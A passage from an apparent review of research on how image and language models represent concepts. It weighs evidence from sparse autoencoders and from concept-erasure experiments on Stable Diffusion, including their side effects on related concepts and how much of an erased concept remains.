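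Xu and colleagues measured how similar each concept's vector was to every other's and checked whether the pattern of similarities stayed the same when the examples in the prompt changed. The pattern's correlation with the one from prompts with 120 examples rose from 0.80 with one example to 0.97 with 24. So a description leads the model to represent a concept in a fairly stable position relative to its other concepts. The similarities also correlated with people's ratings of word pairs at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed vector.

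This is good evidence that a description can evoke much of what the model associates with a word. It is weaker evidence that the two share one stored representation, because the correlation compares descriptions with each other, not a description's vector with the word's own vector. The model also predicts its answer from the same vector, so the measurements may partly reflect preparation for writing "moon". The researchers changed only the prompts, not the model's internals. A natural next experiment would be to erase "moon" and test whether the description still evokes the same associations.

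### Sparse autoencoders

The methods so far start with concepts that the researchers chose. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for the pieces itself. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal signal, x, as a few active features from a long list:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is a unit vector giving the direction of one feature, and each z is that feature's strength, which is zero or positive. In the basic version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths, so that most features stay off. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts or pictures that activate it.

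Some features represent one person. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a first autoencoder's features. It broke a feature for Einstein into more general ones for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This looks much like a base with modifiers. However, Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so if a model can tell the two apart, it must store more about Einstein than these three features. The second autoencoder also had to describe every direction as a sum of a few others, so it could have produced a split like this even if the model never assembles Einstein from parts.

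The number of features is partly the researchers' choice too. When they allow a longer list, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry. Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders contained some features that smaller ones lacked and others that combined the smaller ones' features. They concluded that there may be no single correct list.

The autoencoder's penalty on total feature strength can make a compound concept look like a separate whole. For example, if a model stores "horse" as (1, 0) and "horn" as (0, 1), it could store "unicorn" as their sum, (1, 1). An autoencoder with features for "horse" and "horn" needs a total strength of 2 to describe a unicorn, but with a dedicated "unicorn" feature it needs only √2, or about 1.41. If unicorns are common enough in the data, training may well favour the unicorn feature, and the horse feature will then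 stay off for unicorns. Someone reading the features would wrongly conclude that the two concepts are unrelated.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) found this problem in real language models. A feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S stayed off for the word "short", because a feature for "short" had absorbed that information. They show that the penalty causes this whenever one feature implies another, as "unicorn" implies "horse". Finding a separate unicorn feature, or a horse feature that stays off for unicorns, is therefore weak evidence that the model stores unicorns whole rather than as a horse plus a modifier.

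Changing the features does change what models produce. SAeUron, an erasure method, suppresses the features for a target concept in Stable Diffusion. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAeUron reduced the share of images with nudity from 17.9% to 2.4% on one set of prompts. On a set designed to get around erasure, the share fell from 83.5% but was still 45.7%. However, these results would look much the same whether the model stored the target concept whole or as parts.

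### Image concepts as weighted words

Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, broke concepts down into ordinary words. Their method, Conceptor, looks for a weighted sum of a small number of word vectors that makes Stable Diffusion draw the same kind of picture as the concept's name does. Researchers can then change a word's weight and see how the picture changes. Some concepts depended on a mixture of well-known examples, and others on an artistic style or on several meanings of the same word at once.

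Here the intervention is easy to see, but it acts on a sum of words that stands in for the original concept. If removing a word from the sum removes something from the picture, that word mattered to the sum, but the model may still have drawn the original concept in some other way. The method can describe a concept only as a sum of words, so it would list ingredients even for a concept that the model had stored whole.

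Later methods can impose even more structure. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* builds the right-angle condition for parents and children into its representation of image concepts. That may make an image classifier easier to interpret, but finding right angles there afterwards would not be evidence about how other models store concepts.

### Weights that "cat" and "cat on a table" share

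Mansi and colleagues looked for where Stable Diffusion 1.5 stores a concept. They generated a picture of the concept, used CLIP to score how well it matched the prompt, and calculated how much a small change to each cross-attention weight would affect the score. They call a weight a "concept neuron" if its effect is more than two standard deviations above the average. The term is confusing because a neuron usually means a unit with many weights.

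They compared these weights for "cat", "table", "cat on a table" and "cat under the table", and reported that related concepts overlap. They give numbers only for "cat" and "cat on a table", which share 7 concept neurons and have 17 and 20 "for themselves". It isn't clear whether the 17 and 20 include the shared 7. If they do, "cat on a table" uses 7 of the 17 weights for "cat", or 41%. If they don't, it uses 7 of 24, or 29%. Either way, the set for "cat on a table" lacks most of the weights for "cat", which is surprising if the model uses its concept of a cat to draw a cat on a table.

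These numbers are very small for a model with millions of cross-attention weights, and they depend on the cut-off. They also need a baseline, because some weights may affect the score for almost any picture, and then even "cat" and "volcano" might share several. If the overlap is real, it still doesn't favor storage by parts over overlapping regions. "Cat on a table" and "cat under the table" would make a better comparison, since they differ only in how the same parts are related.

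The erasure method TRuST changes the weights that this search finds, and the target largely disappears. But the set of weights shifts after every training step, so TRuST has to find it again each time. This makes it hard to regard any fixed set as the place where the model stores "cat on a table". A more direct test would be to change only the seven shared weights and see whether the model could no longer generate cats in general.

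### Prototypes as cluster centres

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, also use the word "prototype", but for the centre of a group of similar differences between pictures, not a summary of a category's typical features. For each harmful concept, they wrote 400 pairs of prompts that differ only in that concept, such as a scene with violence and the same scene without it. They generated four pictures from each prompt and turned them into CLIP vectors. Within each pair, they subtracted each vector without the concept from each vector with it, which gives 16 differences per pair and 6,400 per concept. They then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the differences into groups.

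To use the prototypes, Cai and colleagues find a set of text vectors that matches each one. When a user enters a prompt, the program chooses the closest prototype and, if it is close enough, steers the picture away from it at every denoising step:

new prediction = ordinary prediction − β [ε(z, p) − ε(z)]

Here ε(z, p) is the noise the network predicts when prompted with the prototype, ε(z) is the noise it predicts with no prompt, and β sets the strength. The model's weights stay the same.

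The share of pictures flagged by an automatic detector fell from 35.6% to 5.2% across seven kinds of harmful prompt, and from 40.1% to 5.8% for violence. In a test on artists' styles, the method changed pictures in non-target styles less than five rival methods did, but it also changed pictures in the target styles less than four of those methods did.

The prototypes for violence include riots, police scenes, contact sports and people in bars. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" are mainly about graffiti, which the researchers attribute to captions in the training data. So "violence" covers several different things in these pictures, and steering away from bloodshed alone would miss the riots. Steering away from all the violence prototypes could also suppress harmless pictures, such as those of rugby.

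The researchers chose the number of prototypes, using 16 for each harmful concept, two for a cartoon character and one for an artist's style. K-means produces whatever number of groups the user sets, even in data with no natural groups. For two harmful concepts, the researchers varied the number, and erasure improved as they went from one prototype to 16. This supports using several prototypes, but not the claim that the model itself has 16 separate kinds, because with more centres, one will usually be closer to any given prompt even if the differences form a single continuous cluster.

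Each difference measures what adding violence did to a particular scene. If modifiers were purely additive, the same modifier would produce the same difference in every scene, apart from random variation between pictures, and one prototype would be enough. Using several prototypes works better, which suggests that what "violent" adds depends on the base.

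## Erasure experiments and their side effects

Most researchers run erasure experiments to test whether erasure works well enough to use, but the side effects are also evidence about how models store concepts. Nearly all of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4 or a closely related model.

### Erasing cars, red cars and vehicles

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called SEE. It uses 79 everyday objects, such as cars, cups and dogs, grouped into 11 broader categories, such as vehicles and furniture. Each prompt names an object and can add a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue) and a material (wooden, rubber or metallic), as in "a small red wooden car". Because any of these can be left out, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts for each object and 5,056 in all.

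SEE's rule is that erasing a concept should also erase everything below it in this hierarchy, and nothing else. Erasing "vehicle" should remove all cars and buses. Erasing "car" should remove red cars but not buses, and erasing "red car" should not remove cars of other colours.

Saha and colleagues tested six erasure methods and had each edited model draw four pictures for every prompt. CLIP and three models that answer questions about pictures then checked what the pictures contained. The percentages from the CLIP check are:

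| Method | Target and its compounds still appear | Concepts to keep still appear | Attribute appears on the wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |

Erasing an object usually removed its compounds too, but there were many exceptions. For example, the models still drew red birds, whichever method was used to erase "bird". The compounds that survived tended to be the least similar to the target. Some objects were much harder to erase than others. Cars still appeared in 35% of the relevant pictures with UCE and in 81% with SPM. Forks, beds and toasters seemed easy to erase, but even before erasure, CLIP recognised them in fewer than 40% of the model's pictures.

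Of the concepts the models were meant to keep, erasure did the most damage to those most similar to the target. Erasing "cup" reduced the success rate for wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47% with the four methods for which the researchers give figures. Erasing "red car" harmed "red bus", and erasing "green broccoli" left all the models they show unable to draw a green handbag. A handbag has little in common with broccoli except the colour, so this looks like damage to a shared modifier. But erasing "large bed" also left the models unable to draw a red clock, which shares neither an attribute nor an object with "large bed".

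Erasing a category barely affected its members. CLIP recognised vehicles in 96% of the original model's pictures of cars, buses and so on, and in 92% to 95% after the researchers erased "vehicle". In seven of the 11 categories, members of the category still appeared more than 80% of the time with every erasure method. (The paper gives the number of categories as six in one place and eight in another.) If the model stored "car" as "vehicle" plus a modifier, erasing "vehicle" should have done more damage.

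The last column of the table measures *attribute leakage*. The researchers erased an object, such as a bench, and then asked the model for "a wooden bench and a bird". The model left out the bench and drew a wooden bird. A model that stored "wooden bench" as a single unit would have no separate "wooden" to apply to the bird, so leakage is evidence that the model represents at least some attributes separately from objects.

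The evidence is stronger for colour than for size. A doughnut may look large simply because the couch next to it has gone, but judging its colour doesn't depend on that comparison. The wrong object had the colour in 20% of the original model's pictures and in 46% to 50% after erasure. Some of these errors therefore reflect the ordinary problem of giving each colour to the right object, which the model had before erasure.

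Saha and colleagues also compared two ways of erasing a concept together with its 63 compounds. When they erased the whole family at once, the models still generated couches and teddy bears. Erasing the concepts one at a time worked much better, although RECE and MACE left some couch-like objects. This may be because a single edit has to compromise between dozens of targets, whereas each successive edit starts from a model already weakened by the earlier ones. Damage to other concepts could build up in the same way, but the comparison measures only how well the target disappears.

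### Concepts that resemble the target

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) tested five erasure methods on more than 100 concepts. Its benchmark, EraseBench, includes animals that look alike, artists with similar styles and objects that go together.

One of their examples is the ibex, a wild goat with long curved horns. They report that erasing "goat" with MACE or another method, Receler, also removed ibexes completely. But CLIP still recognised an ibex in 33% of pictures with MACE and 45% with Receler, compared with 46% for the original model. AdvUnlearn caused the largest fall, to 14%. Because an ibex is a kind of goat, this loss could mean that the model stores "ibex" as "goat" plus a modifier. Sheep are a better test of resemblance because they aren't goats, and their success rate fell from 99% to between 28% and 95%, depending on the method.

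Erasing an artist also damaged the styles of similar artists. Erasing Claude Monet weakened the style of Camille Pissarro, another Impressionist, and erasing Wassily Kandinsky damaged Kazimir Malevich's geometric style with every method. On average, accuracy for artists similar to the target fell from 69% to between 23% and 61%. We can't tell from these results whether the model stores similar painters in overlapping regions or gives them a common part, such as Impressionist brushwork.

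Erasing "lock" reduced the success rate for keys from 98% to between 30% and 83%, although a key is neither a kind of lock nor similar to one. The obvious connection is that keys and locks often appear together. Erasing cats, goats or seals left the success rate at 100% for houses and hot-air balloons, which Amara and colleagues used as unrelated concepts.

That is hard to reconcile with SEE, where four of the same methods reduced accuracy on the concepts they were supposed to preserve to between 54% and 67%, even though most of these concepts have little to do with the target. EraseBench's unrelated objects may have been too easy to draw, but the losses in SEE still look unusually large. In both benchmarks, though, the damage is worst for concepts close to the target.

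Amara and colleagues then tried to protect tigers and panthers by adding them to the list of concepts the method had to preserve. The model generated these animals better, but it also gradually began to generate cats again as the list grew. This is the most direct sign of overlap in their experiments, since the method apparently had trouble preserving tigers without also preserving part of the cat concept.

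Erasing a character can also make a model worse at drawing fruit. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, erased Pikachu, a yellow cartoon creature, with seven methods and then asked for ten pictures each of several related things. The original model drew a banana 8 times out of 10, and the edited models did so between 1 and 6 times. In the example images, MACE's banana has the wrong colour, which is what we'd expect if erasing Pikachu had damaged "yellow", and three other methods produced no banana at all. The edited models also got much worse at drawing Mickey Mouse, who isn't yellow, so damage to "yellow" can't be the whole explanation.

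Erasing a character may affect its base concept less than it affects other characters. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures how far pictures of other subjects shift when a model unlearns Snoopy, the cartoon dog. An older method shifted pictures of dogs by 2.3, Mickey Mouse by 5.7 and SpongeBob by 8.6. The paper's own method reduced these shifts to 2.0, 4.4 and 7.4. Snoopy therefore seems to overlap more with other cartoon characters than with ordinary dogs. But the older method also shifted pictures of legislators by 6.1, which suggests that some subjects produce larger scores whatever their connection to the erased concept.

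### Concepts that appear with the target

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, studied harmless concepts that often appear in the same pictures as the target. They chose people for nudity, stars for Van Gogh's style and fresh water for the tench, a kind of fish. After each erasure, they prompted the model for the harmless concept and had CLIP choose the best label for the picture from that concept and 80 unrelated objects. The resulting scores correlated at 0.905 with human counts.

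Erasing nudity lowered the model's score for people from 0.97 to 0.11 with a method called STEREO and to 0.36 with AdvUnlearn, but only to 0.95 with MACE and 0.96 with SPM. However, MACE lowered the score for stars from 0.89 to 0.05 when it erased Van Gogh. Since every method started from the same model, the differences in damage must come partly from the methods. A single method's side effects are therefore weak evidence about how the model stores concepts.

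Kim and colleagues' own method largely avoids the problem. It collects words that fit pictures of the target, discards those too close to it or too far from it, and trains the model to preserve the rest. The scores after erasure were 0.94 for people, 0.90 for stars and 0.97 for fresh water. The model can evidently lose most of its ability to draw nudity and still draw people. It is less clear whether the model stored nudity and people separately before erasure, because the training may have separated them.

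### Scenes with several objects

Erasure can also damage a model's ability to combine concepts unrelated to the target. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, used 17 methods to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, then tested the resulting models on prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". On one benchmark, the average score fell by 41% for placing objects correctly in relation to each other, by 29% for giving them the right colours, and by only 10% for giving them the right shapes.

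These averages include a few methods that practically destroyed the model. On GenEval, which the researchers used for 12 of the methods, three models could no longer draw even single objects reliably. Without those three, the average success rate for single objects is 92.5%, the same as before erasure, but the rate for two objects falls from 35% to 27%. So the other models could still draw objects but had more trouble putting two together. GenEval's position scores are of little use here because the original model succeeded only about 3% of the time.

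This resembles the example with arrows, in which erasing a compound left a base and a modifier that the model could no longer combine. But bananas and dogs are not parts of the concept of nudity. Perhaps the edits damaged something the model uses to join concepts in general, like the multiplication rule that Uselis and colleagues found in small models. Or the edits may have made the whole model slightly worse, so the prompts it could barely handle failed first.

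The damage doesn't seem inevitable. A method called ACE removed nudity in 99.5% of the tests and kept the average scores on both benchmarks about the same, although the model got worse at placing objects. SPM also preserved the scores, but it removed nudity only 59% of the time.

### Comparing the damage with the four forms of storage

The damage to shared colours and similar animals is evidence against the general claim that the model stores every compound as a separate whole. If it did, erasing "red car" would leave red buses unaffected.

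Storage by parts explains why erasing an object usually removes its compounds. It also explains why an unattached "wooden" can end up applied to a bird, but not why keys disappear with locks. It predicts that erasing "red car" should damage cars in general as much as it damages red things. The SEE averages can't confirm this because they combine "car" with everything else the model should keep.

If a model stores a compound concept as its parts plus a residual, erasing the compound could do less damage to the parts. The Snoopy result fits this best, since Snoopy has many features that ordinary dogs lack, and generated dogs changed relatively little after he was erased. But the experiment didn't separate Snoopy's residual from the rest of the concept before the erasure, so it can't show that the residual is why dogs changed so little.

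The idea that concepts occupy overlapping regions explains the most results. It predicts that erasing a concept does more damage to concepts that are more similar to it, and it can explain the locks and keys result if things that often appear together overlap. This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any two concepts could overlap in some way. Attribute leakage fits this account least well.

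### Avoiding a concept and destroying it

All these comparisons assume that the method changed the stored concept. It may instead have taught the model to avoid the concept when a prompt names it. The method ESD, for example, trains the network to make a new prediction for the target's name, c:

new prediction = ε(z) − η[ε(z, c) − ε(z)]

The brackets hold the difference between the original network's predictions with and without a prompt, as in Cai and colleagues' formula. Here the prompt is the target's name. The difference points towards the target, so the edited model moves away from the target, and η sets how far. The method identifies the concept to erase only by its name.

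Lu and colleagues tested for what remains after erasure, using ten objects, such as churches and garbage trucks, and three artists' styles. Their most effective test overall was *textual inversion*, which searches for a new word vector that makes the model reproduce sample pictures of the target. In another test, the original model carried out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the target in each test, and how often it recognised unrelated concepts:

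| Method | Target, by name | Target, by textual inversion | Target, in a picture already begun | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 42.7% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 37.8% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 36.5% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 32.5% | 70.4% |
| Task vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 2.4% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 52.2% |

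ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the denoising network more widely. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the target less likely. The task vector method first trains the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction.

All seven methods seem to work when the model is prompted only with the target's name. The other tests suggest that UCE and both versions of ESD mostly steer the model away from the target, while gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the model's knowledge of it. The distinction between avoiding and destroying isn't sharp. When the original model carried out ten steps instead of five, STEREO's figure rose from 3% to 21%. The task vector method resisted textual inversion, but its model could still complete a recognisable *Starry Night* from part of the painting.

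We can learn much about how a model stores concepts from an edit's side effects only if the edit destroys the target concept. If it merely blocks the route from "red car" to the picture, damage to "red bus" means that the two routes overlap, but the concepts themselves could still be stored separately. All six methods in SEE seem to leave much of the target intact. In Kim and colleagues' tests, an attack based on textual inversion produced nudity in 38% to 65% of attempts with those methods, compared with 57% for the original model.

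Recovering a picture of an erased concept doesn't prove that the model still stores the concept. Textual inversion can teach a model a new subject from a few pictures, so it might assemble a garbage truck from concepts the model still has, such as trucks and rubbish. Running textual inversion on a model trained without pictures of garbage trucks would show how often this happens.

Gradient ascent is among the methods that come closest to destroying a concept, but it does too much general damage to show which concepts the model stores together. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised unrelated concepts only 52% of the time. We also can't tell from Lu and colleagues' average for unrelated concepts whether destroying "garbage truck" damaged ordinary trucks too. A better test would destroy one compound with as little general damage as possible and then measure its base, its modifier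 and its lookalikes separately.

### Erasing a word instead of a concept

The simplest explanation for many of these results is that the edits act on words. *VisualErase* notes that many methods redirect prompts about the target. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) trains on pairs of short English prompts that differ only in their subject, such as "cat" and "dog", and always makes the target the subject.

This would explain why, in SEE, erasing "car" removed many red cars but erasing "vehicle" left cars almost untouched. The phrase "red car" contains the word "car", while "car" doesn't contain the word "vehicle". Similarly, "green broccoli" and "green handbag" share a word as well as a colour. In EraseBench, AdvUnlearn reduced the success rate for "cat" from 100% to 19% but left "kitten" at 87%, which would be odd if it had removed the concept of a cat.

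Leakage also fits this explanation. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) points out that many words that tend to occur with a concept are also evidence for it, so editing only the concept's name leaves other words that can still evoke it.

But shared words can't explain all the side effects. "Red bird" survived even though it contains "bird", and erasing "cup" made images of wine glasses worse even though "wine glass" doesn't contain "cup". The explanation can still fit these cases if the edits act on word vectors, because the text encoder gives related words similar vectors and changes the vector for "bird" when "red" comes before it. It then becomes a version of the overlap account, with the overlap in the text encoder, and the denoising network could still store the concepts in some other way.

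Translating prompts should help show whether a method erases a concept or only blocks a word. Moon and colleagues translated their prompts into Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, and erasure generally carried over. However, most of their targets were celebrities, artists and characters, whose names mostly stay the same in translation. Unsafe content, such as violence, is a better test. Six of the seven methods also reduced it in the translated prompts, which is some evidence that they did more than block English words. The exception was MACE, where the target's share of pictures fell from 65% to 34% in English but rose from 32% to 35% in the other languages. This test is also imperfect, because "violence" is almost the same word in several of the languages.

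Other methods also use pictures of the target, which makes them less dependent on wording. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that this improves erasure but risks suppressing unrelated concepts with a similar shape or pose. Shared words wouldn't cause this damage, so some of the overlap probably lies in how the model represents pictures.

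## Methods that replace a concept with its base

Several erasure methods use a compound's base as its anchor, so that a prompt for a unicorn produces a horse. They often do less damage than methods that replace every target with the same empty prompt. This may be because the model stores the base as part of the compound, or because a horse looks like a unicorn, so the model doesn't have to change much.

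### Retraining the model to draw the anchor

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) introduced an early method of this kind in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. One of their targets was Grumpy Cat, a real cat that became famous online for its frown, and the anchor, or replacement concept, was "cat". They used ChatGPT to write 200 prompts about cats and Stable Diffusion to generate 1,000 images from them. They then changed "cat" to "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts and trained the model to treat the two versions alike.

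Formally, the aim is to bring the distribution of pictures for the target as close as possible to the distribution for the anchor. In practice, training minimises a weighted average of

‖ε′(x_t, anchor) − ε′(x_t, target)‖

where x_t is a partly noised picture of the anchor and ε′ is the prediction of the network being trained. At each step, the program treats the anchor's prediction as fixed, so that Grumpy Cat moves towards ordinary cats and not the other way round. But the phrase "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", so the training could still change ordinary cats. To limit this, the researchers also kept training the model on the cat pictures with their original prompts.

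The researchers replaced Snoopy with a dog, Nemo with a fish and R2D2 with a robot in the same way, and replaced the styles of four artists with paintings in general. Related concepts, such as other cat breeds and BB8 (another *Star Wars* robot), mostly survived. They were damaged more when the researchers used no anchor and trained the model to make bad predictions for the target. Even with an anchor there was some damage; for example, the model's imitations of Monet sometimes got slightly worse after it lost Van Gogh's style. The model could still paint *The Starry Night* if the prompt gave the title, until the researchers erased the title too.

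Kumari and colleagues wanted an anchor that was either more general than the target or similar to it, and they tried both kinds for Grumpy Cat. "Felidae", the name of the cat family, worked well, but so did "British Shorthair cat", a breed that is not the base of Grumpy Cat in any ordinary sense. This is only one target, but it suggests that an anchor may not need to be the target's base to work well.

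### Editing the weights with a formula

The method known as UCE does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only the matrices that turn word vectors into keys and values for cross-attention. If W_old is one of these matrices, they look for the new matrix W that minimises

Σ_targets ‖Wc − W_old c*‖² + Σ_kept ‖Wc − W_old c‖²

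Here c is the text vector for a concept and c* is the vector for its anchor. The first sum is small if the new matrix treats each target as the old one treated its anchor. The second is small if the concepts on a list of things to keep come out as before. This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer:

W = (Σ_targets W_old c* cᵀ + Σ_kept W_old c cᵀ)(Σ_targets c cᵀ + Σ_kept c cᵀ)⁻¹

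The edit takes less than a minute. When a name has several tokens, the method matches the last token of the target to the last token of the anchor. The anchor was "art" for an artist's name and the empty prompt for nudity. *Empty SPACE* (2026) also replaces each target with a chosen concept this way, but it adds a term that guarantees the inverse in the formula exists, and it produces a matrix with many zeros.

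Gandikota and colleagues tested UCE on ten kinds of object, erasing one at a time with nothing on the list of concepts to keep. On average, a classifier's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on the erased object and rose from 78.2% to 79.8% on the other nine. The ten include a fish, a church and a chainsaw, so these results give little evidence about damage to closely related concepts. With artists, UCE could erase about 100 styles before the model's other images got noticeably worse. Erasing 500 badly damaged the model, even though the researchers had put the remaining artists on the list to keep. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes methods of this type as efficient but uneven in how well they isolate a target from unrelated features.

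### What happens if the vectors simply add up

This example illustrates what the edit would do to a model that stores compounds purely as parts, and is not a result about Stable Diffusion. Suppose the vector for "red car" is exactly b + m, where b is the vector for "car" and m is the vector for "red". The old outputs are B = W_old b and M = W_old m.

An engineer wants "red car" to produce a car and wants ordinary cars to stay the same:

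W(b + m) = B and Wb = B

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives Wm = 0, so the new matrix maps "red" to zero. For any other noun with vector n, W(n + m) = Wn, so a red apple becomes an apple and a red bus becomes a bus. Adding "apple" and "bus" to the list of concepts to keep wouldn't help, because that protects n but not m.

So the engineer adds "red" to the list too. There are now three demands, and the matrix can't meet them all. If the edit changes the output for the base by x and the output for the modifier by y, the quantity to minimise is

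‖M + x + y‖² + ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

The first term is what remains of the modifier in the compound. Setting the derivatives to zero gives x = y = −M/3:

| | Output the engineer wants | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Car | B | B − M/3 |
| Red | M | 2M/3 |
| Red car | B | B + M/3 |

The compound has moved only two thirds of the way to the base. "Red" has lost a third of its strength for every noun, and ordinary cars have shifted away from red by the same amount. If the engineer gives the first term a very large weight to prioritize erasure, the compound reaches the base, but "red" and ordinary cars each shift by half of M.

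A residual can remove this conflict. If the vector for "red car" is b + m + r, and r is linearly independent of b and m, the matrix can keep Wb = B and Wm = M and set Wr = −M, so that "red car" maps exactly to B. This edit also affects any other concept whose vector has a component along r. If r is small, the matrix must change its response to that direction greatly, so even a slight component may shift the other concept by as much as a whole modifier. Trager and colleagues measured residuals in CLIP's vectors for compounds, so an exact edit may be possible for many compounds but still alter other concepts.

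This arithmetic predicts the kind of damage Saha and colleagues found, where erasing "green broccoli" also made green handbags disappear. Gandikota and colleagues provide some more direct evidence that adding a modifier's vector to a base has roughly the intended effect. To make a profession less biased, they set the output for a word such as "doctor" to W_old(c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂), where a₁ and a₂ are the vectors for "male" and "female", and adjusted the α's until the pictures came out balanced. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from equal numbers of men and women fell from 67% to 22%.

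But the modifiers also changed things they weren't supposed to. In samples of 100 pictures, "person" produced men 50% of the time and "successful person" produced them 88% of the time. "Successful" seems to add "male", much as "wooden" makes people expect a spoon to be large, so an engineer who subtracted "successful" might also remove some of "male".

### Whether the base is the best anchor

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the choice of anchor directly in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, using 25 objects in five groups, such as dogs and vehicles. Each group has a main object and four others that were often among a classifier's top ten predictions for pictures of the main object. For example, "Clumber spaniel" was in the top ten for 315 of 500 pictures of an English springer, another spaniel.

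They first erased each object, using the empty prompt as its anchor, and then used the edited model to generate 500 images of each of the 25 objects. For every pair of objects, they recorded how much erasing one reduced the classifier's success at recognizing the other. The results form a rough map of which concepts depend on which.

The strong effects are local. Erasing the English springer harmed the other dogs but left nearly everything else intact. The exceptions were oboes and bell cotes (small shelters for church bells), which got worse no matter what the researchers erased. The original model already drew these two badly, so they may simply have been easy to disrupt. The same explanation could apply to some of the stranger losses in Saha and colleagues' benchmark, such as the loss of red clocks after "large bed" was erased.

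Erasing one object may also harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first. This asymmetry is a problem for any explanation based only on distance, because the distance between two vectors is the same in both directions. It could arise because some objects are more fragile than others, or because one concept is part of another.

The researchers then tried seven anchors for the same target. A synonym did the least damage to other objects but also erased the least, because the model kept drawing much the same thing. Two unrelated concepts did about as much damage as the empty prompt. The best results in all five groups came from a close relative that wasn't a synonym, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

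Replacing a concept with its base worked less well than replacing it with a close relative. Replacing "English springer" with "dog" still harmed the model's generation of other dogs, and replacing "French horn" with "musical instrument horn" still harmed its generation of other instruments. Erasure was also slightly less complete, at 83% for "garbage truck" replaced with "truck" and 78% for "cassette player" replaced with "audio device". These figures apparently measure the fall in how often the classifier detected the target.

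This looks bad for storage by parts, but the arithmetic is less decisive. Suppose that the two spaniels are b + m₁ and b + m₂, where b is "dog" and both modifiers have length one. Moving the springer to "dog" means moving it a distance of 1. Moving it to the other spaniel means moving it a distance of

√(2 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the modifiers. If the modifiers are at right angles, the distance is 1.41 and the base is the cheaper anchor. If the angle is less than 60 degrees, the other spaniel is cheaper. Two spaniels have long ears and a good deal else in common, so a small angle is plausible, and the model could still be storing them as a dog plus something. It could equally well be storing them as overlapping regions with no shared part.

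Bui and colleagues turned these findings into a method, AGE, which searches for the anchor automatically. At each step, it looks for the anchor that makes the following quantity largest and then changes the network to make it smaller:

‖ε′(target) − ε(anchor)‖² + λ‖ε′(anchor) − ε(anchor)‖²

Here ε is the original network's prediction, ε′ is the edited network's, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An anchor that makes the first term large can't be a synonym of the target. If an anchor makes the second term large, the edit is damaging it, usually because it is closely related to the target. The search covers mixtures of the 100 concepts whose text vectors are closest to the target's.

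They tested AGE on the same ten kinds of object that Gandikota and colleagues used, but erased five at a time and tried to keep the other five. The table shows how often the erased objects were missing from the classifier's top five predictions, and how often the kept objects were among them. AP is an earlier method from the same group.

| Method | Erased objects missing | Kept objects present |
|---|---|---|
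| No erasure | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| AP | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE's advantage is large, but it is smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where AGE kept 83% and ESD kept 75%. The kept objects are again mostly unrelated to the erased ones, so the table shows that a good anchor reduces general damage, but not whether it protects closely related objects.

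The anchors the search finds don't look much like bases. When the target was nudity, the search passed through "model", "drawing" and "toy". The mixtures don't behave like simple sums either. The pictures change smoothly as the mixture goes from "English springer" to "French horn", but not for some other pairs.

### Protecting the base while erasing its members

Another way to use the base is to erase many of its members at once and protect what they share. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that when other methods erase more and more celebrities, the model gets worse at drawing people in general. A shared word can't be the cause, because celebrities' names don't contain the word "person". Either the celebrities and "person" share something inside the model, or so many edits eventually damage everything the model draws.

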